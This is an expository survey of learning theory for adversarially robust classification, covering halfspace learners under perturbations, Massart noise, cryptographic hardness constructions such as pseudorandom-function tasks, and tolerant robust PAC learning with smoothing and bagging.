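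Algorithms for α = 1 exist, but they are slow when ε is small. The 2019 paper cites one by Ben-David and Simon whose running time grows roughly like (1/ε)^(1/r²). At r = 0.1, making ε ten times smaller would multiply the running time by about 10^100.

### Guessing which examples to trust

The 2020 algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues relaxes both requirements. It builds on an online learner, which receives examples one at a time and revises its weights after each mistake. Here a mistake is an example that the current weights classify with margin at most (1 − ν)r. If some halfspace has margin above r on every example, the learner makes at most M mistakes, no matter how long the sequence is.

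For ℓ2 perturbations, a version of the perceptron shows where M comes from. Start with w = 0 and add yx to w after each mistake. Let u be a unit vector with margin above r on all the examples. Each update raises u·w by at least r, so after T updates ‖w‖ is at least rT. But each mistake has a small margin, so an update adds at most (1 − ν)r + 1/(2‖w‖) to the length of w. Once ‖w‖ exceeds 1/(νr), that is at most (1 − ν/2)r. Together,

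rT ≤ ‖w‖ ≤ 1/(νr) + 1 + (1 − ν/2)rT,

which gives T ≤ 2/(ν²r²) + 2/(νr).

With noisy data, no halfspace may have a large margin everywhere. Let B be the set of training examples on which the best halfspace fails at r. If the online learner receives an example from B, the mistake bound no longer applies. The algorithm can't recognize the members of B, so it guesses:

1. Run the online learner on a list of examples, which starts empty, to get weights w.
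2. Collect the set E of all training examples on which w has margin at most (1 − ν)r.
3. If E is empty, output w. Otherwise toss a coin, and output w if it comes up heads.
4. If it comes up tails, add a random member of E to the list and return to step 1. After M + 1 rounds, stop and output w.

If the current w is not good enough, E has more than α times as many members as B, so a random member of E lies outside B with probability at least 1 − 1/α. This is at least (α − 1)/2 when α is at most 2. The coin toss halves this bound, so the round succeeds with probability at least (α − 1)/4. If w is good enough, the algorithm outputs it with probability ½.

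The good rounds can't continue forever. M + 1 examples from outside B, each a mistake for the weights at the time, would violate the mistake bound. So a single run outputs a good halfspace with probability at least

((α − 1)/4)^(M+1).

This probability is tiny, so the algorithm repeats the run about as many times as its inverse and keeps the halfspace that fails on the fewest training examples. With α = 1.1 and M = 10, that would be 40^11 runs, or about 4 × 10^17.

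For finite p, a known online learner due to Gentile has M of order (p − 1)/(ν²r²), and the total time is

(1/(α − 1))^O(p/(ν²r²)) · poly(n/ε).

For ℓ∞ perturbations, M is of order log n/(ν²r²), which puts the dimension under the exponent:

n^O(log(1/(α − 1))/(ν²r²)) · poly(1/ε).

Setting p to order log n in the first formula gives the exponential part of the second. For fixed r, ν and α, both running times are polynomial in n, but under ℓ∞ perturbations the degree of the polynomial grows with 1/r². The number of samples is modest in both cases, of order p/(ε²ν²r²) in the first and log n/(ε²ν²r²) in the second. The proof uses half of the shrinkage for training and the other half for the difference between training and test data, so the mistake bound applies with ν/2 in place of ν.

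### How much time a smaller radius saves

For ℓ2 perturbations and r = 0.1, the exponent depends on ν as follows, up to a constant factor:

| Shrinkage ν | Radius factor γ | Guaranteed radius | 1/(ν²r²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.09 | 10,000 |
| 0.25 | 1.33 | 0.075 | 1,600 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.05 | 400 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.01 | 123 |
| 1 | No robustness | 0 | 100 |

Raising ν from 0.1 to 0.5 divides the exponent by 25. If α = 1.1 and the hidden constant were 1, the number of runs would fall from 10^10,000 to 10^400. Neither is feasible, so at this radius the trade matters only in theory. At r = 0.5 and ν = 0.5, the exponent is 16.

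Most of the reduction in the exponent comes while γ is small. Raising γ from 2 to 10 cuts the remaining radius by four fifths but divides the exponent by only about 3. Even with no robustness, the exponent can't fall below 1/r².

The running time depends on νr, the difference between the tested radius and the guaranteed radius. For a guarantee at radius 0.05, the running time has an exponent of 400 if the learner is compared with a halfspace tested at 0.1, and 100 if the halfspace is tested at 0.15. The larger test radius gives a weaker error bound, because OPT_r increases with r.

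### The lower bound for ℓ∞ perturbations

Diakonikolas and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound for ℓ∞ perturbations. For some constant ν > 0 and every constant α below 2, no proper learner runs in time f(1/r) · n^o(1/r²) · poly(1/ε), for any function f. Their proof assumes the Gap Exponential Time Hypothesis (Gap-ETH), which is the conjecture that no randomized algorithm can, in time subexponential in the number of variables, distinguish satisfiable 3SAT formulas from formulas in which every assignment violates at least a fixed fraction of the clauses.

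The reduction in the proof shows that a much faster learner would give a much faster algorithm for a problem called Label Cover. This holds without Gap-ETH, which is needed only as a reason to think that no such algorithm exists. According to UA.News, OpenAI has announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). Gap-ETH is a stronger assumption than ETH, so the disproof, if correct, would refute Gap-ETH too and remove this reason for thinking that Label Cover is hard.

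An instance of Label Cover has k left vertices, each of which must receive one of many labels. Each edge translates its left vertex's label into a label for its right vertex. A labeling covers a right vertex if the labels of all Δ of its neighbors translate to the same label. The task is to distinguish instances in which some labeling covers every right vertex from instances in which, for every labeling, most right vertices have no two neighbors that agree. Trying all labelings takes time N^O(k) for an instance of size N, and under Gap-ETH no algorithm is much faster.

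The halfspace has one weight for each pair of a left vertex and a label. In simplified form, a labeling corresponds to weight 1/k on each of the k pairs it chooses and 0 elsewhere. The reduction builds a test example from a group of right vertices such that every left vertex has exactly one neighbor in the group. It assigns a random sign to each pair of a right vertex and a label, and each coordinate of the example copies the sign of the right-vertex pair it translates to. The example's label is +1.

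If the labeling covers every right vertex, the Δ neighbors of a vertex share one sign. The score is then a sum of k/Δ independent terms of size Δ/k, so its typical size is √(Δ/k). If no two neighbors agree, the score is a sum of k independent terms of size 1/k, so its typical size is 1/√k. With k = 100 and Δ = 4, the typical sizes are 0.2 and 0.1, and the score reaches margin 0.2 on roughly 16% of test examples in the first case and about 2% in the second.

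Further examples force the learner to spread its weights as intended. The tested radius r is of order 1/√k, so k is of order 1/r², and an N^Ω(k) lower bound for Label Cover gives an n^Ω(1/r²) lower bound for learning. Older reductions tested only a few weights at a time. Since each weight is about 1/k, their margins were at most of order 1/k, which would give an exponent of only 1/r.

The signs are symmetric, so even the intended halfspace gets a negative score on about half of the test examples. A halfspace can fail on at most all of them, about twice as many, so the method stops at α = 2.

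The result's published constants put the shrinkage ν below 10^−20, so it rules out only learners that keep practically the whole radius. Diakonikolas and colleagues leave open whether a learner with ν = 0.9 could be much faster under ℓ∞ perturbations. They could not rule this out even for ν = 1, where the learner only needs low error on unperturbed examples.

More is known for ℓ2 perturbations. The 2019 paper by Diakonikolas and colleagues shows that, under ETH, a proper learner with any constant α needs time of about 2^(1/r²), even for plain error. Most of this result would follow from a weaker assumption. A learner whose time grew like 2^((1/r)^1.99) would solve the gap version of 3SAT on N variables in time of about 2^(N^0.995), so assuming that no algorithm is that fast is enough to rule out such a learner.

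The same paper also shows, assuming only NP ≠ RP, that no proper learner with constant α can run in time polynomial in n, 1/ε and 1/r together, even for plain error. Some superpolynomial dependence on 1/r is therefore unavoidable for ℓ2 perturbations.

### The 2019 algorithm

The theorem for the main algorithm in the 2019 paper bounds the learner's plain error relative to OPT_r, but gives no guarantee on perturbed points. Diakonikolas and colleagues note in a remark that a small change in the constants extends the guarantee to robust error at 0.99r, or at any fixed fraction of r below 1, with a longer running time.

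The algorithm improves a weight vector w in stages. If w is not good enough, many of the examples it fails on have a large margin under the best weights u. For each such example x, u − w has a large inner product with x, so u − w has a sizable component along the directions in which the failed examples vary most. The algorithm finds these directions as the top eigenvectors of a matrix, tries every point of a fine grid in the space they span, and adds each point to w as a separate guess. Over all stages, the spaces searched in a successful sequence of guesses have at most about 8/((α − 1)r²) dimensions in total, so the total time is about 2^(1/((α − 1)r²)), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent.

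The 2020 algorithm replaces 1/(α − 1) in this exponent with its logarithm. For α = 1.01, this reduces the term from 100 to 4.6. The algorithm also works for every ℓp norm with p ≥ 2, while the eigenvector method works only for ℓ2.

A learner can also save time by accepting more error. For large α, a second algorithm in the 2019 paper runs in time about (1/ε)^(1/(αr)²), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. The perceptron runs in polynomial time with α = 1/r, so at r = 0.1 its plain error can be ten times OPT_r.

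Improper learners run faster when the goal is plain error. The 2019 paper cites algorithms with α = 1 whose running time grows like 2^(1/r), again up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. At r = 0.1 the exponent is about 10 instead of 100. But the number of samples these algorithms need is also exponential in 1/r, while the proper learner needs only about 1/(ε²r²).

### Massart noise

Massart noise lies between random flips and agnostic noise. Each point x has its own flip probability β(x), which the learner doesn't know and which is guaranteed only to be at most β. Some labels may always be correct while others are wrong almost half the time.

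Two papers from January 2025 gave nearly optimal algorithms for learning halfspaces with an ℓ2 margin of r under this noise. The papers are *A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas and Zarifis) and *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin* (Chandrasekaran, Kontonis and colleagues). Both algorithms output a halfspace with error at most β + ε after about 1/(r²ε²) samples, up to logarithmic factors. The best earlier proper algorithm needed about 1/(r⁴ε³). At r = ε = 0.1, the number of samples falls from about 10 million to about 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

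Both papers bound the standard classification error, measured without perturbations. Their algorithms rely on the assumption that the data has a margin to learn quickly, but the theorems don't bound the margin of the learned halfspace. The true halfspace is robust at radius r on the noiseless labels, but the learned one may pass arbitrarily close to many data points.

The Perspectron, an algorithm by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, updates its weights w after every example. It moves w toward yx, with strength 1 − β if w disagrees with the label y and strength β if it agrees. When w predicts the true label, these moves cancel on average if the flip probability is exactly β, and favor the true label if it is lower.

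It then divides each move by |w·x| + r. Without this division, the moves would correspond to a loss that counts each mistake in proportion to |w·x|, so mistakes near the hyperplane would hardly matter. Dividing by |w·x| alone would make every mistake count equally, but the moves could become arbitrarily large, which adding r prevents. Diakonikolas and Zarifis use a similar weight, 1/max(|w·x|, r/2).

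The bound β + ε can be much larger than the best possible error, which is the average of β(x). If a tenth of the points have flip probability 0.2 and the rest have flip probability 0, the true halfspace has error 0.02, but the theorems guarantee only 0.2 + ε. Diakonikolas and Zarifis cite strong evidence that no polynomial-time algorithm can do better than β + ε in general.

This is also why relabeling does not restore the radius under Massart noise. With random flips, a halfspace with error close to β agrees with the true labels almost everywhere. But in the last example, which has Massart noise, a halfspace with error 0.2 could be wrong about the true label of nearly a fifth of the points, and a sample relabeled by it may not be robustly separable at any radius.

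Moving the training points before learning doesn't work either. The worst perturbation of a point depends on its label, so positive and negative copies of the same point move in opposite directions. Wrong labels can then end up concentrated in separate regions instead of occurring at random at each location, which makes the problem one of agnostic learning.

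## Constructed tasks where no reduction of the radius helps

The NP-hardness proof for quadratic classifiers covers only proper learners. Theorists have built classification tasks whose robust solution depends on a secret key to rule out every efficient learner. In the most extreme of these tasks, some classifier withstands changes to about an eighth of the input bits, but no efficient learner finds one that withstands a change to a single bit.

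### A secret key behind a visible label

*Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) constructs this task from two standard tools. Inputs are bit strings, and a perturbation's size is the number of bits the adversary flips.

One tool is a family of pseudorandom functions F_k, one for each n-bit key k, which map strings to single bits. Anyone with the key can compute F_k quickly, but without it no polynomial-time algorithm can tell F_k from a truly random function, even after seeing the function's values at many points it chooses. The other tool is an error-correcting code, which encodes a message as a longer string of m bits, with m proportional to n, so that a fast decoder can recover the message after any m/8 of those bits are flipped.

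The task fixes a random key k, which the learner does not see. Each example then arises in four steps:

1. Draw a random string x of n − 1 bits and a random class, 0 or 1.
2. Append F_k(x) to x if the class is 0, and the opposite bit if the class is 1.
3. Encode the resulting n bits as m bits.
4. Put the class itself in front, as one extra bit.

Plain learning is trivial because the first bit always gives the correct label. A robust classifier ignores that bit, decodes the rest, computes F_k(x) with the key and checks whether the appended bit matches. It is correct whichever m/8 bits the adversary flips. There are only 2^n keys, so by the earlier bound for finite lists of classifiers, a learner with unlimited time could find a good classifier by trying every key on a number of examples proportional to n.

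Suppose the adversary sets the first bit of every test example to 0, which changes at most one bit. The correct answer then depends on whether the appended bit equals F_k(x). The string x is almost certainly new, since there are 2^(n−1) possible strings, so a classifier that is right noticeably more than half the time would predict F_k at a new point better than chance. This is impossible for a truly random function, so the classifier would distinguish F_k from a random function, which contradicts pseudorandomness.

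With m = 8,000, the tested radius is 1,000 flips, and every efficient learner fails even at a radius of 1 flip. This rules out every γ up to 1,000. A larger γ would reduce the guaranteed radius to less than one flip, which is equivalent to requiring only ordinary accuracy. The argument does not depend on the form of the learner's output, so it also covers improper learners.

The construction requires only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) gives a version that starts from any class of functions that is hard to learn in the ordinary sense. This version repeats each input bit 2k + 1 times and appends the label. A majority vote over the copies of each bit corrects up to k flips, so a robust classifier exists. But once the adversary overwrites the label, the learner faces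 the original hard problem.

### How much radius other tasks take away

*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) was the first paper to use cryptography in this area. In its task, one class consists of random strings and the other of outputs from a generator that does arithmetic modulo N, the product of two large primes. Anyone who knows the primes can recognize the outputs, but to anyone else they look random under the quadratic residuosity assumption, a standard assumption about arithmetic modulo N. An extra coordinate again reveals the label.

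The paper claims that an efficient classifier can withstand flips to a constant fraction of the bits. But Degwekar and colleagues point out that, although the primes help to recognize an intact generator output, nobody knows how to use them to repair a damaged one. Trying every way to undo c flips takes about n^c steps, which is polynomial only for constant c. A slow classifier does withstand large perturbations, because the generator's outputs are so sparse that few random strings lie near one.

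This affects how to interpret γ. If every robust classifier is slow, an efficient learner fails because it has no suitable classifier to output, however well it learns. Degwekar and colleagues also construct such tasks by replacing F_k with a function that no efficient algorithm can compute on typical inputs.

Another constructed task needs no extra bit for the label. One class contains the codewords of a binary linear code of length 8n, and the other contains the same codewords with every bit flipped. Gaussian elimination recovers the code from examples and separates the classes. After random bit flips, separating them becomes as hard as learning parity with noise (LPN), which means solving linear equations modulo 2 when some are wrong.

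The robust classifier relies on a secret matrix with n rows whose product with every codeword is zero. Each row has t ones, where t is an odd number close to √n/3, and no column has more than t. One flip therefore changes at most t entries of the product, and √n flips change at most n/3 of the n entries. Because t is odd, flipping every bit of a codeword turns the product from all zeros to all ones. The classifier can thus count the ones and compare the result with n/2. (The published threshold is n, which the count can never exceed.)

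The adversary in the proof flips t random bits, so the theorem rules out only γ up to about 3. A smaller radius does help on this task. If the adversary flips c·log₂ n bits, the learner can pick 6n of the 8n positions at random, assume they are intact and solve for the codeword. Each flip falls outside the chosen positions with probability about 1/4, so all of them do with probability about n^(−2c), and polynomially many attempts are enough. An efficient learner can therefore achieve a γ of order √n/log n.

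A similar task uses learning with errors (LWE), in which the equations hold modulo a large number q and the errors are small numbers.

| Task | Radius some fast classifier withstands | Radius where efficient learners fail | Values of γ excluded | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudorandom function | m/8 flips | 1 flip | Up to m/8 | One-way functions |
| Generator modulo N | Any constant number of flips | 1 flip | Any constant | Quadratic residuosity |
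| Binary code | √n flips | About √n/3 flips | Up to about 3 | LPN |
| Code modulo q = n³ | About q/n per coordinate, ignoring logarithms | About q/n² per coordinate, ignoring logarithms | Up to about n, ignoring logarithms | LWE |

### Statistical queries and cryptographic assumptions

In an earlier task by Bubeck and colleagues, the secret is a subspace instead of a key. Inputs are points in d dimensions. Along most directions, both classes follow the same Gaussian distribution. Along the directions of the secret subspace, each class clusters around its own set of values, and the two sets interleave. One extra coordinate is 0 for one class and a small number ρ for the other, so it reveals the label.

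A classifier built with knowledge of the subspace withstands perturbations of some constant Euclidean length C. The hardness result applies at every radius above ρ, and ρ can be arbitrarily small, so no fixed γ is large enough for all such tasks.

This result concerns statistical query (SQ) learners. An SQ learner chooses a function of an example and its label, and receives the function's average over the distribution, with a small error, rather than seeing individual examples. Gradient descent, logistic regression and many other standard methods work this way. The clusters match a Gaussian in many of their moments (the averages of t, t², t³ and so on), so almost any query gives nearly the same answer regardless of the subspace. Bubeck and colleagues prove that an SQ learner needs exponentially many queries, even when the errors are exponentially small.

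The proof relies on no unproved assumption, but it does not cover algorithms that exploit individual examples. In 2018, the only known problems with exponential SQ hardness and a polynomial-time algorithm involved linear equations over finite fields. *Non-Gaussian Component Analysis via Lattice Basis Reduction* (2021) added a problem much closer to the hidden-subspace task. If the values along a single hidden direction are discrete or nearly discrete, the LLL algorithm finds that direction efficiently. *SQ Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis with Weaker Assumptions* (2024) proves that SQ algorithms fail even in the discrete case, so SQ hardness there does not imply hardness for all efficient algorithms. The task of Bubeck and colleagues falls outside the discrete case because Gaussian noise blurs its clusters.

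Cryptographic bounds apply to every polynomial-time algorithm but depend on an assumption. *Continuous LWE* (Bruna, Regev and colleagues, 2020) gives such a bound for a close variant of the hidden-subspace task in which the clusters are evenly spaced. An efficient algorithm for this variant would give an efficient quantum algorithm for lattice problems that cryptographers consider hard in the worst case. *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE* (2022) links the problem directly to ordinary LWE.

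Such assumptions can weaken over time. In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that its AI models had found for some problems on structured lattices. The algorithm beats earlier methods only at key sizes far larger than those in use. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026), the company said that three accompanying papers increased its confidence in unstructured lattices, which ordinary LWE relies on. The pseudorandom-function task is less vulnerable to such discoveries because it works with any one-way function.

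### Do artificial tasks matter?

A critic can fairly say that these tasks are hard because their designers made them so, since photographs do not contain a pixel that reveals the label and an encoded message that hides it. Bubeck and colleagues call hardness for natural distributions the most important open question for their thesis. The binary-code task partly answers the criticism because it has no planted label, though random codes are not much like photographs either. Its learner can generate fresh examples of both classes but still cannot classify them robustly.

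The tasks rule out a general method for turning any efficient learner into an efficient robust one, even if the method may reduce the radius to as little as one bit flip. Such a method would break the pseudorandom function when applied to the rule that reads the first bit. A theorem that guarantees a useful radius must therefore use some property of the classifiers or the data. The ellipsoid method, for example, uses the fact that a polynomial is linear in its coefficients.

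A conversion that loses no radius is still possible under the stronger premise that an efficient learner for a class works on every distribution and the adversary has only N possible perturbations. The learner trains to plain error ε/N on randomly perturbed copies of the examples, which keep their original labels. If the resulting classifier is not robust on an example, at least one perturbation of that example causes an error, and the random choice picks that perturbation with probability 1/N. The robust error is therefore at most N · ε/N = ε. For c flips among m bits, N is roughly m^c, so the conversion is efficient for constant c.

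This conversion does not work on the pseudorandom task because the task's plain learner needs the first bit to be intact. Random flips sometimes change that bit, and then no efficient learner can reach the required error. The task is therefore a counterexample to conversions that start from a learner succeeding on one data distribution, but not to all conversions.

### Robust learning or cryptography

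Degwekar and colleagues also prove a converse. Suppose a task has a robust classifier, but a single efficient adversary defeats every efficient learner. The robust classifier can still tell the two classes apart after the adversary's perturbations, so the perturbed distributions are very different, yet no efficient algorithm can learn to distinguish them. By a standard theorem, any such pair of distributions yields a one-way function if an efficient algorithm can sample from them. One-way functions can be used to build secret-key encryption.

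Some tasks can be used to build public-key encryption. To encrypt a bit, the sender generates an example of the corresponding class and perturbs it, and the receiver decrypts it with the robust classifier. This requires a way to generate new examples and a way to create the task together with its robust classifier. The binary-code task meets both requirements and leads to Alekhnovich's encryption scheme. The pseudorandom task does not meet the first requirement, because nobody can generate new examples without the key.

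Degwekar and colleagues call this a win-win because either efficient robust learning is possible or its failure yields useful cryptography. They would be surprised if image classification produced encryption schemes. They therefore suggest that when a natural task has a robust classifier, an efficient algorithm for learning one probably exists but hasn't been discovered yet.

That inference is weaker than it looks, because the theorem needs a single adversary that works against all learners. Attacks on neural networks usually search for weaknesses in the particular network. Degwekar and colleagues do not know whether hardness against such tailored attacks implies cryptography, so robust image classification could be intractable without yielding a one-way function.

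The construction by Gourdeau and colleagues exposes a similar gap. Theorists believe that hard-to-learn classes alone are not enough to build one-way functions. Each learner might fail on a different function in the class, whereas cryptography needs a way to sample problems that are hard for every learner.

### When the examples do not contain the answer

Gourdeau and colleagues also found a limit for monotone conjunctions that is unrelated to computing time. A monotone conjunction outputs 1 exactly when all the bits in some fixed set are 1. The inputs are uniformly random n-bit strings. A perturbation counts as harmful if the classifier disagrees with the true function at the perturbed point, so the true function has zero robust error at every radius.

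Suppose the adversary may flip 20 bits and the true conjunction depends on 40. A random input satisfies it with probability 2^(−40), about one in a trillion, so a million examples will almost certainly all have label 0. A conjunction of 40 other bits fits these examples equally well. On about half of all inputs, at least 20 of those other bits are already 1, and the adversary can set the rest to 1. At the resulting point the two conjunctions almost always disagree, so any answer is wrong for one of them. Since the learner cannot tell which conjunction is true, it will make robust errors on a constant fraction of inputs for at least one of them.

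In general, no learner succeeds with polynomially many examples once the number of flips grows faster than log n. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* strengthens this result by showing that the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of flips. Efficient learning is possible with order log n flips because short conjunctions produce enough positive examples to reveal their bits, and an adversary can rarely flip enough bits to satisfy long ones.

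This is consistent with the earlier result that a number of examples proportional to the VC dimension is enough at the full radius, because that result compares the classifier's output with the label of the unperturbed point. By that standard, the 40-bit conjunction itself has robust error of about one half, while a classifier that always outputs 0 is almost perfect.

The limit in the pseudorandom task is computational, because a learner with unlimited computing time could try every key and recover the full radius. Unlimited time would not help with long conjunctions, where both candidates fit the data and the learner lacks the information to choose between them.

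Letting the learner request the labels of inputs of its choice has the opposite effect. It can find a conjunction exactly with n requests by starting from the string of all ones, setting one bit at a time to 0 and checking whether the label changes. A pseudorandom function stays unpredictable at new points even after such requests. Reducing the radius also works for conjunctions. A learner that cannot handle √n flips can still handle order log n, which corresponds to a γ of order √n/log n.

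## Comparing the learner with a competitor held to a larger radius

The task built from a pseudorandom function stays hard even if the learner gives up almost the whole radius. In tolerant robust learning, the learner gives up only a small share of it. This model was originally meant to reduce the number of training examples needed, but two proofs from 2026 show that the same reduction is possible at the full radius, so the remaining case for tolerance is about computation.

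Ashtiani and colleagues introduced the model in 2022. With OPT_r again the best robust error in F at r, the learner must output a classifier h with

err_{r/γ}(h) ≤ OPT_r + ε, where γ = 1 + τ.

The labels may be noisy, h may lie outside F, and the definition sets no limit on running time.

At the time, *VC Classes Are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) gave the best general learner for the full radius. The learner boosts many members of F and combines them in a vote, and it works for every class of finite VC dimension Δ and every kind of perturbation. The number of examples it needs grows like Δ times the dual VC dimension Δ\*, up to logarithmic factors, and Δ\* can be as large as 2^(Δ+1) − 1, which is 2,047 for Δ = 10. According to Montasser, the learner also makes on the order of m^Δ calls to robust empirical risk minimization ("robust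 training" from here on) when it has m examples.

### Perturbing the data and smoothing the output

Engineers have trained classifiers on randomly perturbed examples since at least 1996, when the technique helped with handwriting recognition. Many also average a classifier's answers over random points near the input. Ashtiani and colleagues combine the two techniques:

1. Move each training point to a random point within r of it, and keep its label.
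2. Run an ordinary, non-robust learner on the moved points to get a classifier g.
3. Give each new point z the majority answer of g within distance r − r/γ of z.

Suppose the adversary moves a test point x to some z within r/γ. The small ball around z then lies inside the ball of radius r around x, and it fills a fraction (1 + 1/τ)^(−n) of the larger ball's volume. If g is wrong on less than a third of that fraction of the larger ball, then wherever the adversary puts z, g is wrong on less than a third of the small ball, so the majority answer is correct.

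The difficulty is that g's ordinary error on the moved points must be below ε/3 times (1 + 1/τ)^(−n), and the number of examples needed grows accordingly. For τ = 0.1, this multiplies the sample size by 363 in two dimensions and by about 10^817 for an image of 784 pixels. The method runs in polynomial time only if the dimension is fixed and the class has an efficient ordinary learner. It also requires clean labels.

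Prediction takes little computation by comparison. At least two thirds of the points in the small ball give the correct answer, so a vote among 83 random points from it is correct with probability 99%, provided the adversary can't foresee which points the classifier will draw.

Ashtiani and colleagues use an example on the line to show that this method needs some tolerance. The data are again at −1 and +1, and the adversary can make any change smaller than 1. Only a threshold at exactly zero is robust, and the learner has no chance of finding it, because a random perturbed point never lands exactly there. If the guarantee need only hold at radius 0.5, any threshold within 0.5 of zero works. The learner is sure to find one once a perturbed training point lands within 0.5 of zero on each side, which happens with 99% probability after 40 examples. For γ = 1.1, reaching the same probability takes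 about 230 examples.

### Fewer examples, but a harder training step

Boosting removes the exponential dependence on the dimension. Each round shrinks the error by a constant factor, so the number of rounds needed to reach an error of (1 + 1/τ)^(−n) grows like n·log(1 + 1/τ). Ashtiani and colleagues use this to build a learner that needs about Δn·log(1 + 1/τ)/ε examples, ignoring further logarithmic factors. For 784 pixels and τ = 0.1, the factor n·log(1 + 1/τ) is about 1,880. The learner also handles noisy labels, with ε² replacing ε in the number of examples.

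The theorem bounds only the number of examples. The boosting runs over every point in the balls around the training data, and with noisy labels the learner must first find the largest subset of the sample that some member of F classifies robustly. Neither step has an efficient algorithm in general.

*Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* gives a simpler learner that is also proper. The adversary may move x anywhere in an arbitrary region, and the competitor is evaluated on the same region expanded by a distance a. The learner picks a random distance s between almost zero and a, expands every region by s, and runs robust training once.

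Choosing s at random protects against sudden jumps in the smallest achievable training error. This error never decreases as s grows, and any jumps add up to at most 1, so a random s rarely falls just after a large one. At a typical s, expanding the regions slightly more or less hardly changes this error, so the learner's result is comparable with the competitor's.

The proof also requires the class to be regular, meaning that every point lies in a ball of some fixed size on which the classifier is constant. Halfspaces are regular, but quadratic classifiers are not, because sgn(c² − x²) is +1 only on an interval of length 2c, and c can be arbitrarily small. The paper handles quadratic classifiers with a different bound, which replaces Δ with the adversarial VC dimension for balls.

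Tolerance matters for such general regions. The paper shows that without it, no proper learner can learn even the halfspaces whose boundary must pass within distance W of the origin. Every such halfspace outputs +1 somewhere on a sphere of radius slightly above W. The proof divides this sphere into patches, labels every training point −1, and assigns each point a region made of many patches. Each halfspace then makes robust errors on some of the points, and the learner can't tell from its sample which points it can safely get wrong.

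The learner also needs a way to access the regions other than random sampling. If it can only draw random points from regions of diameter D, the number of draws it needs can grow like (D/a)^n.

*Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2025) drops the regularity condition. With clean labels, its learner runs robust training once at r and smooths the result over balls of radius r − r/γ, as before. If the smoothed classifier is wrong at some z within r/γ of x, the trained classifier must be wrong on more than half of the small ball around z. A suitable finite set of test points inside the larger ball contains a point from every set of errors that large. The proof therefore has to control only finitely many perturbations per example, and the logarithm of their number enters the sample bound. The learner does not need access to these points.

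For noisy labels, the learner uses a grid instead of smoothing. It trains robustly against an adversary who may move points only to grid points within r, then gives every input the answer at its nearest grid point. A finite grid reduces the number of examples but does not make training easy. At γ = 2 under ℓ∞ perturbations, the cube around a 784-pixel image contains around 2^784 grid points, and checking a quadratic classifier on all of them is still a form of quadratic programming.

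Smoothing or rounding produces an output outside F, and in general this is unavoidable. Ashtiani and colleagues prove in the 2025 paper that for any limit on τ, some class of VC dimension 1 has no proper tolerant learner. The earlier class whose members output −1 at a few isolated spots suggests why. If the spots lie near the centers of the balls, they stay inside when the radius is reduced, but a majority vote over a small ball erases them.

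### Full radius without extra examples

The two bagging proofs from 2026 removed the original reason for tolerance. With clean labels, bagging needs about Δ/ε examples, so the factor n·log(1 + 1/τ) disappears even though γ falls to 1.

| Learner | γ | Examples with clean labels, up to logarithms | Training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturb and smooth (2022) | 1 + τ | (Δ/ε)(1 + 1/τ)^n | One ordinary training run |
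| Boosting and smoothing (2022) | 1 + τ | Δn·log(1 + 1/τ)/ε | Boosting over whole balls |
| Random expansion (2022) | 1 + a/s for balls of radius s | Δn/ε² | One robust training run |
| Train robustly and smooth (2025) | 1 + τ | Δn·log(1 + 1/τ)/ε | One robust training run |
| Bagging (2026) | 1 | Δ/ε | About Δ\* robust training runs |

Montasser's proof shows why a vote succeeds where a single classifier can fail. Robust training might return different classifiers on different random samples. For each test point x, let φ(x) be the perturbation of x that the largest share of these classifiers gets wrong. Because φ does not depend on any one training sample, we can treat φ(x) as the input and apply ordinary learning theory. Each classifier is robust on its own training points, so it is correct at φ(x) for every x among them. On a new point, the average share of classifiers that are wrong at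 φ(x) is therefore of order Δ/m, up to a logarithm that a sharper bound removes.

To defeat a majority vote, the adversary needs one perturbation that fools at least half of the classifiers. By the bound above, such a perturbation rarely exists. Against a single classifier, the adversary can choose a perturbation that exploits that classifier's mistakes, and the bound does not rule this out.

Hanneke and Shaeiri prove their version by counting. They form subsamples by keeping each example with probability ½, and ask how many examples the vote would get wrong if it were trained without them. For each such example, they fix a perturbation at which the vote fails. A classifier trained on a subsample containing the example is always right at this perturbation, so a classifier that is wrong there must come from a subsample that omits the example. At most a fraction 2^(−j) of the subsamples can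 therefore produce a given pattern of j mistakes. The VC dimension limits the number of possible patterns, and together these limits imply that the vote would get at most 60Δ examples wrong when trained without them.

The expected robust error of the vote is then at most 60Δ/m. For halfspaces on images of 784 pixels, about 471,000 examples reduce this bound to 0.1, whatever perturbations the adversary uses. The exact vote includes all 2^m subsamples, but randomly choosing on the order of Δ\* of them works nearly as well.

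The same argument gives proper learners for some classes. Suppose that for any vote among members of F, some member agrees with the majority wherever fewer than 1/k of the votes dissent. Hanneke and Shaeiri show that a proper learner then keeps the full radius with about kΔ·log k/ε examples. The classes of VC dimension 1 on which proper learners fail therefore cannot satisfy this condition for any k.

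Tolerance can still reduce the number of training runs. Montasser proves that a learner that can access the class only through robust training sometimes needs at least Δ\* runs at the full radius, however many examples it has. With fewer runs, its robust error exceeds 1/5 with probability at least 1/3 on some distribution. For Δ = 10, such a learner can need 2,047 runs, while the 2025 tolerant learner needs one for any Δ.

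This comparison overstates the benefit for familiar problems. Montasser's lower bound uses specially constructed perturbation sets, so it does not show that balls require that many runs. For halfspaces, Δ\* is about as small as Δ, and robust training with clean labels is efficient at the full radius, so no tolerance is needed.

### When robust training itself loses radius

The known efficient algorithms for robustly training quadratic classifiers already lose radius. Neither 2026 paper analyzes bagging with such an algorithm, but the argument still holds with clean labels, because it only requires every trained classifier to belong to F and to be correct within r/γ of its own training points. The vote therefore has robust error of order Δ/m at radius r/γ, so bagging loses no additional radius.

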